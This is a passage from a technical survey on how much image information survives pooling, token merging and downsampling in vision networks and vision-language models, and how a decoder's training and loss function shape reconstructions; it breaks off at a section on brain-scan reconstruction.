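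A similar problem arises when the clock of an analogue-to-digital converter runs unevenly, so the converter measures a signal at slightly wrong and unknown times. Weller and Goyal (2010), in *Bayesian Post-Processing Methods for Jitter Mitigation in Sampling*, also try to estimate the average of all signals that fit the measurements. This average is not a linear function of the measurements, even if the signal and the noise are Gaussian. In their simulations, an algorithm that approximates it did significantly better than the best linear estimate. A decoder with nonlinear layers should therefore be able to correct some shifts that a fixed filter cannot.

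Distortions in the reconstructions are only an approximate guide to distortions in the features, because a decoder like f_test may add its own. In *EQ-VAE*, Kouzelis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2025) shrank or rotated the features of standard autoencoders before decoding them. The resulting pictures were much worse than those decoded from the features of a shrunken or rotated image. Convolutions treat a shifted input like the original, but not a rescaled or rotated one. S3Pool squeezes some parts of a feature map and leaves others at full size, so some of the damage in its reconstructions may come from the decoder's poor handling of rescaled features.

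### The same comparison with random noise

No one has published an experiment that trains both decoders on S3Pool features, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the equivalent comparison for Gaussian noise in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*. Their features come from a frozen DINOv3 encoder, and a small trained encoder adds the fine detail that DINOv3 leaves out. They first trained a decoder on clean features, then fine-tuned copies of it on noisy ones. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for three noise levels at test time.

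| Noise during decoder training | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| always 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| random, between 0 and 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

At a noise level of 0.1, fine-tuning with random noise raised the PSNR by 6 dB, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. The noisy features therefore still contained enough information to avoid about three quarters of the first decoder's error, which arose because that decoder had not been trained on noise. Likewise, a poor picture from a decoder that never trained on S3Pool's samples is weak evidence that sampling destroyed information.

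Fine-tuning at a fixed noise level raised the squared error on clean features almost fivefold. Liu and colleagues suggest that the decoder stopped using fine detail in the features. Fine-tuning at random noise levels mostly avoided this, perhaps because a decoder can estimate the noise level from the features and adjust to it. The decoder trained at 0.1 was not the best one at 0.1. An ideal decoder for that level would be, so training fell short. Fine-tuning also added an adversarial loss, which rewards realistic images, so noise is not the only difference between the first row and the others.

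Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, found a similar drop in reconstruction quality with encoders that were frozen entirely. Adding noise while training the decoder raised rFID from 0.49 to 0.57 for DINOv2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches of images. They attribute the increase to lost fine detail. Each encoder was the same with and without the noise, so the increase comes from the decoder and not from what the features retain.

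Gaussian noise changes each number separately and moves nothing, so none of these figures carries over directly to random rows and columns.

### Average features and average pictures

There are two ways to take the randomness out of a reconstruction. One can average the features over many draws and decode the result once, or decode every draw and average the pictures. The results agree if the decoder is linear, but in general

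$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\tilde z]\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde z)\big]$$

For the edge after the fourth pixel, the sampled features average 0.01, 0.24, 0.76 and 0.99. A decoder that has learned that every row has one sharp edge could still draw this edge cleanly in the right place. Averaging the pictures from f_test instead gives a blurred edge, 0.01, 0.01, 0.24, 0.24, 0.76, 0.76, 0.99, 0.99. *Nonuniform Sampling for Random Signals Bandlimited in the Linear Canonical Transform Domain* (2018) reports a related result from signal processing, that sampling at randomly shifted times gives the same second-order statistics (averages and correlations) as filtering the signal and then sampling it regularly.

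Dropout raises the same question, because networks trained with it normally replace the random mask with its average at test time. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) calls the resulting discrepancy the inference gap and says its size is largely unknown. *Maxout Networks* (2013) points out that there is no gap for a stack of linear layers, or for a deeper network that is linear over the range of inputs that different masks produce.

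Zeiler and Fergus found that two ways of averaging over stochastic pooling gave almost the same classification error on CIFAR-10. Averaging the class probabilities from 100 random draws gave 15.12%, and a single pass with averaged features gave 15.2%. One random draw gave 17.49%. Two methods can agree on the class of an image and still lead to quite different reconstructions.

An experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggests that the choice matters more for deep layers. They interpolated between the features of two photographs and decoded the results. From CONV5 they got an overlay of the two photographs, much like an average of the pictures themselves, so that decoder behaves almost linearly between two images. From FC6 one image gradually changed shape into the other, which a linear decoder would not produce.

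Decoding many draws of one image also yields a map of the variance at each pixel. For a fixed image x, the average error over draws splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(\tilde z)-x\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde z)]-x\rVert^2 + \sum_p \mathrm{Var}\,f_p(\tilde z)$$

where p runs over the pixels. With f_test and the edge after the fourth pixel, the total is 1.03, of which 0.24 is the error of the average picture and 0.79 is variance. The variance is 0.18 at each of the four middle pixels and 0.01 at each of the outer ones. In a photograph, one would expect high values along outlines and in textures, and low values in a clear sky.

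A map of the variance across draws would show which parts of the picture depend on the draw, which are not necessarily the parts where the layer lost information. A clear sky looks the same however far its rows move, and a decoder that ignored its input and always returned the average training image would have no variance anywhere. Averaging the reconstructions is also a flawed way to measure retention, because the average has a low error from combining many draws, whereas the next layer of the network receives only one. Zhai and colleagues published a single draw for each test image, so readers cannot compute the variance or the average from their figure.

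### Random samples and window averages

Whether a random sample or a window average retains more depends on which images the decoder has to tell apart. If windows have two pixels and the only possible images are (0, 1) and (½, ½), the average is ½ for both. A random sample is 0 or 1 for the first image and ½ for the second, so it always identifies the image. If the possible images are instead (0, 0) and (0, 1), the averages are 0 and ½, which always separates them, but a random sample of the second image is 0 half the time, as it always is for the first.

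The average is better than a sample for the step edge because it determines the edge's position exactly, but a sample may be better for fine texture because averaging cancels the contrast. Switching S3Pool from sampling to test mode can therefore add information about some images and remove it about others. The layer computes both outputs from the full-size map, so neither can contain more information about the image than that map does.

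### Stochastic pooling

Unlike S3Pool, the stochastic pooling of Zeiler and Fergus keeps the regular grid of windows and makes only the choice inside each window random. If the rectified values in a window are a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer outputs a_i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

For a window with the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0, the layer outputs 0.9 with a probability of 75%, 0.2 with 17%, 0.1 with 8%, and never 0. In test mode, it outputs the weighted average of 0.72, which lies between the maximum of 0.9 and the plain average of 0.3.

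The value drawn from a pooling window goes to the same place in the output whichever position it came from. A trained decoder without switches would therefore receive features that vary in strength but not in position. The small deformations in Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet pictures of a horse probably come from the switches, which return each value to its original position in the window.

Zeiler and Fergus also made such pictures for other kinds of pooling. With max pooling, many of the photograph's edges were visible, much as with stochastic pooling. With average pooling, there was no recognisable structure. Average pooling has no maximum whose position the deconvnet could use, so the lack of structure does not show that average pooling retained less. In the same paper, networks trained with average and max pooling had almost equal errors on CIFAR-10, 19.24% and 19.40%.

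The sampling rule also explains why the horse disappeared when Zeiler and Fergus drew positions with equal probability. Under the normal rule, a position where the filter did not respond has zero probability, so the drawn positions mark the places where it did. Positions drawn with equal probability are unrelated to the image. The lower layers matter most because their maps have the finest grid, so their positions hold the most spatial detail. The experiment does not show how much a decoder could recover from the sampled values alone.

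### Dropping and binarising AlexNet's features

Dosovitskiy and Brox altered AlexNet's features in two ways before passing them to decoders trained on clean ones. In the first, they set a random half of the values to zero, as dropout does. In the second, binarisation, they kept each value's sign but set every magnitude to the same constant. Both times they rescaled the result to preserve the feature vector's norm.

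Dropping half the values degraded the reconstructions more than binarising all of them did, even in the layers where AlexNet had used dropout during training. Binarisation changed the reconstructions from FC6 least and hardly changed those from FC7. After rectification no value in these layers is negative, so a binarised FC6 vector records only which of its 4,096 units are active. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that this pattern contains virtually all the information FC6 holds about the image.

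Dropout may be so harmful because the decoder cannot distinguish the zeros it creates from ordinary zeros, which normally mean that a unit found nothing. Randomly dropping half of the active units therefore falsifies the pattern of which units are active, whereas binarisation leaves it intact. Another test only partly fits this explanation. Dosovitskiy and Brox dropped the weakest half of the active units and binarised the rest. For FC6 and FC7 the reconstructions became only slightly worse, although this also removes half of the pattern. The size of a value may indicate how much its unit matters, even if the decoder does not need the exact number.

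When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet jointly with the decoder as an autoencoder, the reconstructions were very sensitive to both disturbances. The robust pattern therefore seems to come from training for classification with dropout, not from the architecture.

As with f_test, these decoders had never trained on disturbed features. The results measure how much the decoders rely on each property of the features, and a decoder trained on half-empty vectors would probably recover more. Neither disturbance moves values, so in a convolutional layer the values that survive dropout keep their positions on the grid.

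### Image patches in unknown positions

In a vision transformer, positions can be removed without changing any feature values. The network cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a learned signal for the patch's position, called the positional embedding. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) studied whether someone who intercepts the tokens partway through such a network can reconstruct the image. Their main network, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 196 patches. They tried two protections, shuffling the tokens and dropping some of them.

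They first trained a convolutional decoder on tokens in their original order. They scored its reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Across depths, SSIM averaged 0.700 for tokens in order and 0.246 for shuffled tokens. The decoder drew each patch's content at its token's position, as f_test does with the edge.

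The shuffled tokens still contained information about their original positions. Leggio and colleagues trained a second network to predict which of the 196 positions each token came from. A linear predictor was almost perfect in the early layers but much less accurate in the deep ones. A small transformer that reads all the tokens together remained accurate in every layer. When they used the transformer's predictions to put the tokens back in order, the same decoder produced images about as good as those from unshuffled tokens. Nearly all of the drop from 0.700 to 0.246 therefore came from the decoder's assumption about order rather than from lost information.

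To find out how much the positional embedding contributes, Leggio and colleagues removed it and fine-tuned the early blocks so that the network could still classify images. They then retrained the whole attack. With shuffled tokens from ViT-B/16, the attack reached an SSIM of only 0.36 to 0.39 at the four depths listed, from block 2 to block 8. In an MAE network of the same size, the SSIM rose with depth, from 0.38 after block 2 to 0.50 after block 8. They attribute this to MAE's training, which requires the network to learn how patches fit together. The attack seems to recover position partly from the content of the patches, and more so in a network trained to fill in missing patches. But fine-tuning may have changed the features in other ways, so the lower scores may not be due to position alone.

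Dropping tokens damages the reconstruction more than shuffling them does. Leggio and colleagues removed a fixed number of tokens at random after each block, predicted the positions of the remaining ones, and trained another network to fill the gaps before decoding. In the settings they examined most closely, 36 to 56 of ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens remained. Reconstruction quality fell substantially only at the later depths. For MAE, with 36 to 46 tokens left, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth.

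The content filled in for the missing parts of these images could have come from two sources. Each transformer block mixes information between tokens, so the remaining tokens may contain information about patches whose own tokens were dropped. The gap-filling network may also have added plausible content learned from other photographs. Dropping the same number of tokens before the first block would distinguish the two, because the remaining tokens would then contain information only from their own patches, and the network would have to infer the rest.

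## Measuring the loss from pooling in current vision encoders

In an October 2026 study by Calvo-González and colleagues, averaging each 4 × 4 block of tokens from a frozen vision encoder roughly quadrupled the squared error of the reconstructed images. The study used the same encoder and decoder size for every pooling rule, so it comes close to the before-and-after comparison set out earlier. Measurements of the pooling steps inside working vision-language models (language models that also accept images) are far less conclusive.

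### Pooling in a vision transformer

A vision transformer downsamples the image when it makes its first tokens. It turns each patch, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, into one token, which is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. The tokens keep their grid positions through all the transformer blocks, and the roughly one thousand numbers in each token correspond to the channels of a convolutional network. Neighbouring tokens can therefore be pooled like neighbouring positions in a feature map.

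Vision-language models pool because every extra token adds to the language model's computation. Gemma 3 uses plain average pooling. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches and averages the grid down to 16 × 16, reducing 4,096 tokens to 256.

Other models join tokens instead of averaging them. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL merge each 2 × 2 block into a single token, which covers a square 28 or 32 pixels wide (*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, 2026). The newer Qwen3.8 places the four tokens end to end and passes the result through a small two-layer network (*ResVision*, 2026). InternVL3.5 uses pixel shuffle to go from 32 × 32 tokens to 16 × 16 (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Pixel shuffle moves the values of four tokens into one longer token.

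Joining the tokens in a block into one longer list of numbers loses nothing, because each number's position shows which token it came from. Any loss happens in the later layers that shorten the list. Averaging immediately removes the differences between the tokens in a block.

### Representation autoencoders

Recent decoders for frozen features are usually transformers too. In the representation autoencoders of Zheng and colleagues, the decoder processes all the tokens together and outputs one patch of pixels for each. Its training loss combines the average absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss, so the output is no longer an estimate of the expected pre-image. A decoder trained only on squared error might reach a higher PSNR from the same features.

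The size of the decoder affects the result. With DINOv2 features, Zheng and colleagues lowered rFID from 0.58 to 0.49 by replacing their smallest decoder with their largest. Changing the encoder's size made less difference, with scores between 0.49 and 0.52.

The choice of layer matters more. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summed the outputs of several layers of a frozen DINOv3-L encoder instead of using only the last one, which kept the number and length of the tokens the same. PSNR rose from 18.93 dB with the last layer alone to 27.03 dB with 23 layers, cutting the squared error to less than a sixth. When the last layer gives a low PSNR, earlier layers may therefore still hold the missing detail.

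Combining layers can also hide detail, because averaging over depth, like averaging over neighbouring positions, can make different inputs produce similar features. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) trains a decoder to accept many different combinations of DINOv3-L layers. The decoder reached 25.13 dB from a single layer about halfway through the encoder, but only 23.77 dB from a combination of seven layers.

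### PoolDINO: the same features under different pooling rules

Calvo-González and colleagues developed PoolDINO to speed up image generation with representation autoencoders. With a quarter of the tokens, their generator ran 3.7 times as fast, and its FID with guided sampling was almost unchanged (1.09, against 1.08 without pooling). To choose a pooling rule, they first compared how well images could be reconstructed from the pooled tokens.

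Their encoder is DINOv3-L with frozen weights. For a 256 × 256 image, it produces a 16 × 16 grid of tokens with 1,024 numbers each, and they average each token over seven layers. The unpooled grid holds 262,144 numbers, or 1.33 for each of the image's 196,608 pixel values. Pooling in 2 × 2 windows reduces the ratio to 0.33, and pooling in 4 × 4 windows reduces it to 0.08.

After pooling, they copy each token back to every position in its window. The decoder, a transformer with 28 blocks, therefore always processes 256 tokens and uses the same amount of computation. They trained every decoder for 16 passes through ImageNet with the same loss, which has the same three parts as in the original representation autoencoders. The table gives results on the ImageNet validation set. Its fourth column converts the difference in PSNR into a ratio of squared errors.

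| Pooling | Tokens | PSNR (dB) | Squared error relative to no pooling | LPIPS | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 256 | 22.74 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| average, 2 × 2 | 64 | 19.58 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| average, 4 × 4 | 16 | 16.64 | 4.1 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| maximum, 2 × 2 | 64 | 19.17 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| maximum, 4 × 4 | 16 | 16.22 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.72 |
| learned, 2 × 2 | 64 | 22.25 | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
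| learned, 2 × 4 | 32 | 21.88 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| learned, 4 × 2 | 32 | 21.85 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| learned, 4 × 4 | 16 | 21.45 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

For 4 × 4 averaging, PSNR falls by 22.74 − 16.64 = 6.10 dB, and

$$10^{6.10/10} \approx 4.1$$

The typical pixel error grows from about 7% of the brightness range to about 15%. Maximum pooling does slightly worse than average pooling at both window sizes. Bruna and colleagues also found the two methods to be close when they inverted pooled digits and image patches.

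Changing the decoder can shift reconstruction quality by about 1 dB even without pooling. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, two decoders given the same seven-layer features scored 22.58 and 23.77 dB. The 0.49 dB loss from learned 2 × 2 pooling is smaller than that difference, so it could easily change with another training recipe. The losses from averaging, 3.16 and 6.10 dB, are much larger.

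Some of the loss from averaging may come from how the decoders were trained. Calvo-González and colleagues added random noise of strength up to 0.8 to the pooled tokens during training and removed it for evaluation. Without pooling, the decoder gets sixteen tokens with separate noise for each 4 × 4 window and can partly cancel the noise by comparing them, but with pooling it gets only one noisy token. Averaging also shrinks the differences between images, while the noise stays the same size. A learned pooling rule can offset this by making its outputs larger. Repeating the comparison without training noise would show how large this effect is.

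The factor of four also can't be applied directly to Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 averages over 4 × 4 blocks too. It uses a different encoder, SigLIP, and larger images, so 256 tokens remain after pooling, compared with only 16 in PoolDINO, where each token represents a sixteenth of the picture.

### How much a pooled token can hold

Learned pooling takes all the numbers in a window, puts them in one long list x, and computes

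$$y = Ax + b$$

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every window. For a window of m tokens, averaging is the special case

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\,[\,I\;\;I\;\cdots\;I\,], \qquad b = 0$$

where I is the identity matrix. The best learned rule therefore can't do worse than averaging on the loss it is trained to minimise.

A learned rule can do better than averaging. Suppose a window has two tokens, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and the image depends mostly on the first number of each. Averaging gives (a₁ + b₁)/2 and (a₂ + b₂)/2, so it loses the difference between a₁ and b₁. A learned rule could instead output (a₁, b₁), which is the same length as the averaged token but keeps the first number from both original tokens.

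Calvo-González and colleagues trained this rule together with the decoder. Their 21.45 dB for 4 × 4 learned pooling therefore shows how much image detail 1,024 numbers can hold when the pooling rule is trained for reconstruction. It does not show what an existing pooling layer retains, because joint training suits the features to the decoder, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders. The comparison does show that 4 × 4 averaging loses much more detail than its output size requires.

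The learned rule differs considerably from averaging. Both keep 1,024 directions out of the 4,096 in a 2 × 2 window or the 16,384 in a 4 × 4 window. Calvo-González and colleagues measured how much the two sets of directions overlap, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap was 0.50 for 2 × 2 windows and 0.23 for 4 × 4 windows.

They also compared the learned rule with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the features vary most. For 4 × 4 windows, the learned rule preserved only 38% as much of the features' variance as principal component analysis did. Most of the variance that principal component analysis preserves is evidently not needed to rebuild the image to within 1.3 dB of the unpooled result. A pooling rule that preserves more of the features' variance does not necessarily preserve more of the image,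 although no one decoded images from the principal components to test this directly.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers helps explain why merging neighbouring tokens works at all. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) found that DINOv2 tokens become less similar the further apart they are in the image, so neighbours share a lot of content. A single token contains little repetition, since capturing 95% of the variance took 594 of its 768 dimensions, compared with 21 of 588 for raw pixel patches. Shortening the tokens should therefore lose more information than merging similar ones, although averaging neighbours still removes the differences between them.

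In the same study, Calvo-González and Fleuret trained a transformer to compress the whole DINOv2 grid to 2,048 numbers, about 1% of the original. Dividing these numbers among 64, 32 or 16 tokens gave an rFID of 0.96, 0.97 or 1.19, respectively. The transformer could combine grid tokens from anywhere in the image, but when it produced 32 tokens, most of these each encoded one connected region, much like a pooling window. When it produced 16, most encoded horizontal stripes. The researchers suspect that this less efficient layout explains the drop in quality.

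### Classification, segmentation and depth

Calvo-González and colleagues also tested the pooled features on three other tasks. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on ImageNet. For segmentation, a new transformer assigned each pixel to one of 150 classes. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For depth estimation, the score is the average error as a fraction of the true distance, so lower is better.

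| Pooling | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.31% | 46.86% | 0.0817 |
| average, 2 × 2 | 85.33% | 42.59% | 0.0869 |
| learned, 2 × 2 | 83.47% | 39.38% | 0.0895 |
| average, 4 × 4 | 85.33% | 36.76% | 0.0997 |
| learned, 4 × 4 | 80.80% | 38.61% | 0.1022 |

The pooling rules rank in almost the reverse of their order for reconstruction. Learned pooling gives much better reconstructions than averaging but does worse in five of the six comparisons here. The exception is segmentation with 4 × 4 windows.

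The classification result for averaging, however, doesn't show what averaging loses. The classifier receives only the average of all the tokens, and averaging them within equal-sized windows first doesn't change that average. The difference between 85.31% and 85.33% must come from rounding or from the classifier's training.

Learned pooling does reduce accuracy. With 4 × 4 windows, the learned rule kept 80.80% accuracy, while a randomly chosen projection to 1,024 numbers kept 84.21%. Training for reconstruction seems to have favoured details of appearance over information that a linear classifier can use. A more powerful classifier might recover some of the difference.

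Like reconstruction errors, segmentation scores depend heavily on the network that reads the features. When Calvo-González and colleagues started the segmentation network from the trained image decoder's weights instead of random ones, the score for 2 × 2 learned pooling rose from 39.38% to 45.38%. Without pooling, it rose by only about one point, to 47.81%. Most of the information that 2 × 2 learned pooling seemed to lose was therefore still in the features, but the first network had failed to extract it. Calvo-González and colleagues report no such test for averaging, so it is unclear whether averaging or learned pooling would do better with networks started this way. Starting from the decoder's weights hardly changed the depth errors.

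### Token mergers in vision-language models

PoolDINO adds pooling to an encoder that was trained without it, but the mergers in the Qwen models are part of the trained system. Decoding the mergers' inputs and outputs would therefore measure the loss in a pooling step that a model uses.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Meituan on a model for text, images and sound, compares reconstructions from the Qwen encoder's frozen features before and after the merger. From the features before the merger, a small transformer decoder reached a PSNR of 18.16 dB. The same kind of decoder reached 30.52 dB from an encoder with random weights. After the merger, the Meituan team saw "noticeable degradation", which they attribute to the coarser grid. They show example pictures but give no score for the merged features, so the size of the loss is unknown.

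The small decoder may cause part of the loss, because it has to split each merged token back into four patches. For the finished model, the team trained a 400-million-parameter decoder that begins with a learned layer to undo the merger. This decoder worked from a further compressed version of the merged tokens and still recovered the layout of the image and its objects, although the pictures were too smooth. The merged tokens must therefore retain at least that much information.

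In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to use the merged tokens in Qwen2.5-VL to rebuild the features from before the merger, rather than the image. In their setup, the merger turns 576 tokens of 1,280 numbers each into 144 tokens of 3,584 numbers each. This reduces the number of tokens by 75%, but the total number of values by only 30%.

Li and colleagues' network had an average squared error of 1.069. They had scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, so a network that ignored the merged tokens and always returned the average features would score about 1. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the merger destroys all the information in the features. But the error was the same to three decimal places on all five image collections they tested, as one might expect from a network that hardly responds to its input.

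But the merged tokens clearly contain information about the image. When Li and colleagues used them to search for photographs of the same bird species, the top result was correct 10.65% of the time, compared with 4.23% for the features before the merger. The more likely explanation is that the rebuilding network failed to learn. A test on LLaVA, whose connector merges no tokens, supports this explanation. A simple network rebuilt LLaVA's features with an error of about 0.05, while a transformer given the same task had an error of about 0.23. The network for Qwen2.5-VL was a much larger transformer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate loss in the connector from the limitations of the rebuilding network.

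*ResVision* reports that in Qwen3.8, fine spatial phase weakens within a single token. Phase is the exact position of the stripes in a fine pattern. When the features don't determine that position, a decoder trained with squared error produces grey instead of stripes.

### Grid size and training objective

A smaller input image also leaves fewer tokens for the same scene. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP and SigLIP2 at 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels, which give grids from 14 × 14 to 32 × 32. Each token has 768 numbers and represents a patch of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, so the ratio of features to pixel values is 1 at every resolution. Reconstructions still improved as resolution increased. Each token covers about 1/1000 of the scene at 512 pixels, compared with about 1/200 at 224 pixels.

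The scoring method probably exaggerates this improvement. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared embeddings from networks that take 224- or 256-pixel images, so 512-pixel reconstructions had to be shrunk to half their width or less, which hides small errors.

The comparison between the two encoders is more reliable because both use the same grids and scoring at each resolution. SigLIP2's advantage was statistically significant at every resolution (p < 0.01), but these tests account only for variation between images, not between training runs of the decoder. If the advantage persists across training runs, the loss from pooling may also depend on how the encoder was trained.

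## What the decoder adds by itself

A decoder can draw a detail correctly even if the features do not contain it, because training also teaches it what photographs usually look like. For a frozen network Φ without random layers, the two contributions can be written down separately. Let p(x) be the probability of a photograph x before anyone has looked at its features. Once the features turn out to be φ₀, the probability becomes

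$$p(x\mid\varphi_0)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(x)}{\sum_{x':\,\Phi(x')=\varphi_0}p(x')} & \text{if }\Phi(x)=\varphi_0\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The features rule out every photograph that would have produced different ones. The relative odds of the remaining photographs depend only on the prior p(x), which the decoder has to learn from its training images.

### Colour and brightness from grey images

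Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on three older image descriptors, all computed from greyscale versions of photographs. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides an image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and records the strength of the edges in each direction, using 31 numbers per cell. SIFT describes the surroundings of distinctive points, and local binary patterns (LBP) compare pixels with their neighbours. None of these descriptors contains colour, but the decoders were trained to reproduce the original photographs in colour.

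The reconstructions often had the right colours, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. Some areas were grey, for instance on people, presumably because clothes come in many colours. Occasionally the colours were wrong.

The descriptors carry statistical information about colour, since grass has a recognisable texture and is usually green. But if someone recoloured a lawn without changing its greyscale version, the descriptors would stay the same and the decoder would still reconstruct it as green. By contrast, when Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of an apple, the reconstruction from AlexNet's class scores changed with it, so that colour did come from the features.

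HOG normalises the strength of its edges, so it should not encode how bright an image is, yet the decoder reconstructed dark regions as dark. A small constant in the normalisation could have let information about overall brightness through. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 or by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. The decoder therefore gives all three versions about the same brightness, so it can match the brightness of only one of them.

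Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the decoder may use the pattern of edges in a cell to tell real edges from noise, add up dark-to-light edges across the image, or recognise objects and give them their usual brightness. Adding up edges uses information in the features, because an edge shows which side is lighter. The usual brightness of an object comes from the training images. They did not measure how much each process contributes.

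Reconstructions from HOG had an error of 0.24 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for two earlier methods. By the conversion used above for AlexNet, this leaves about 12% of the pixel variance unexplained, half as much as for AlexNet's last pooling output. The error can therefore be low even when the features omit colour entirely.

### The effect of the loss function

With squared error, an ideal decoder averages the remaining photographs, and the blur marks where they differ. A decoder can avoid blur by picking one of these photographs at random, with the probabilities p(x | φ₀). Its outputs then have the statistics of real photographs. But the original x and the pick x̂ both vary independently around the average m, so the expected squared error doubles and PSNR falls by 3 dB:

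$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x-m\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2$$

If a realistic decoder scores much more than 3 dB below a squared-error decoder on the same features, it is not using some of the information in those features.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that realism and accuracy conflict for any measure of error, not only squared error. Always choosing the most probable image doesn't avoid this conflict. They tested this rule on noisy versions of a set of handwritten digits and blank images. Blanks made up only about 9% of the set, but because they were identical, a blank was far more probable than any particular image of a digit. As the noise increased, the restored images were more and more often blank.

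There are also compromises between the average and a random pick. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the lowest squared error D possible when the outputs' distribution lies at a distance P from that of real images:

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here D* is the error of the average and P* is its distance from real images. The best compromise blends the average with a fully realistic output. In the earlier two-pixel case, the average (½, ½) has an error of 0.5 and a random pick has an error of 1. The halfway compromise is to output (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75) at random, with an error of 0.625. This looks much sharper than the grey average, although the pooled value contains no information about which pixel was bright.

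In practice, two additions to the loss make a decoder's reconstructions sharper. One is a perceptual loss such as LPIPS, which compares the reconstruction's features with the original's in another network. Blau and Michaeli point out that different images can have the same features in that network, partly because of its own pooling layers. The decoder can then draw a texture sharply in slightly the wrong place with little or no increase in the perceptual loss. The other addition is an adversarial loss, which uses a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from photographs and is lower when that network classifies a reconstruction as a photograph. This loss need not compare the reconstruction with the original image.

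A decoder can produce more realistic images while matching the original pixels less closely. In *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (2025), fine-tuning a decoder with an adversarial loss improved rFID to 0.50 but lowered PSNR. *SSDD* (2025) reports lower LPIPS but also lower PSNR for a diffusion decoder, which builds the image by removing noise. The decoded details were sharp but could differ from the original where the features were highly ambiguous.

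*DecQ* (2026) shows that reconstructions can be similarly realistic but differ greatly in accuracy. A representation autoencoder and SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained for reconstruction, had similar rFID scores of 0.69 and 0.61. Their PSNRs were 19.13 and 26.90 dB, a sixfold difference in squared error. The encoders differ too, so the decoder's loss doesn't explain the whole gap. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) gives examples of such errors from two representation autoencoders, whose decoders changed lettering and the structure of faces.

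### Generative decoders

The decoder adds the most when the features are very small. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compresses the output of a frozen DINOv3 encoder to 16 tokens of 16 bits each, or 256 bits in total, compared with 1.2 million bits for an uncompressed 224 × 224 image. The decoder uses these 16 tokens to generate 196 tokens for a separate pretrained autoencoder, which turns them into pixels.

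The reconstructions had an rFID of 2.40, close to the 1.83 that the pretrained autoencoder achieves from its own tokens. When Kim and colleagues replaced the generative decoder with a single-pass decoder, rFID rose to 28.80. They trained the compression together with each decoder, so the 16 tokens may also have changed. Since rFID measures realism, the two scores don't show which version was closer to the original photographs. But 256 bits cannot specify every blade of grass, and Kim and colleagues say that the decoder synthesises textures and lighting to fit the objects and layout in the tokens.

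At such small sizes, a decoder may add more than texture. The review *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) reports that generative methods can produce entire large structures that were not in the original when the bit rate is extremely low, for example 0.01 bits per pixel. For a 224 × 224 image, 256 bits is about half that rate.

Lee and Hong (2026), in *Variable-Length Tokenization via Learnable Global Merging for Diffusion Transformers*, found a similar pattern with 32 tokens. The larger version of Semanticist, which uses a diffusion decoder, had an rFID of 1.40, close to the 1.37 of their own system, which uses an ordinary decoder. But Semanticist's PSNR was poor, which they attribute to its decoder.

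A correct detail from a generative decoder is harder to interpret than a wrong one. In *PiD* (2026), the standard decoder of an image autoencoder garbled small text, while a diffusion decoder rendered it correctly and sharply from the same features. The features may have contained the letters in a form that the standard decoder couldn't use, or the diffusion decoder may have completed familiar words from a few legible strokes. Testing with random strings of letters would help to distinguish these explanations, because the diffusion decoder couldn't infer missing letters from familiar words.

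### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

Some of the most direct tests of this problem come from research that uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person sees. A scanner records activity at thousands of points in the brain, called voxels. A regression model converts the recordings into an image network's features, and a generator turns those features into a picture.

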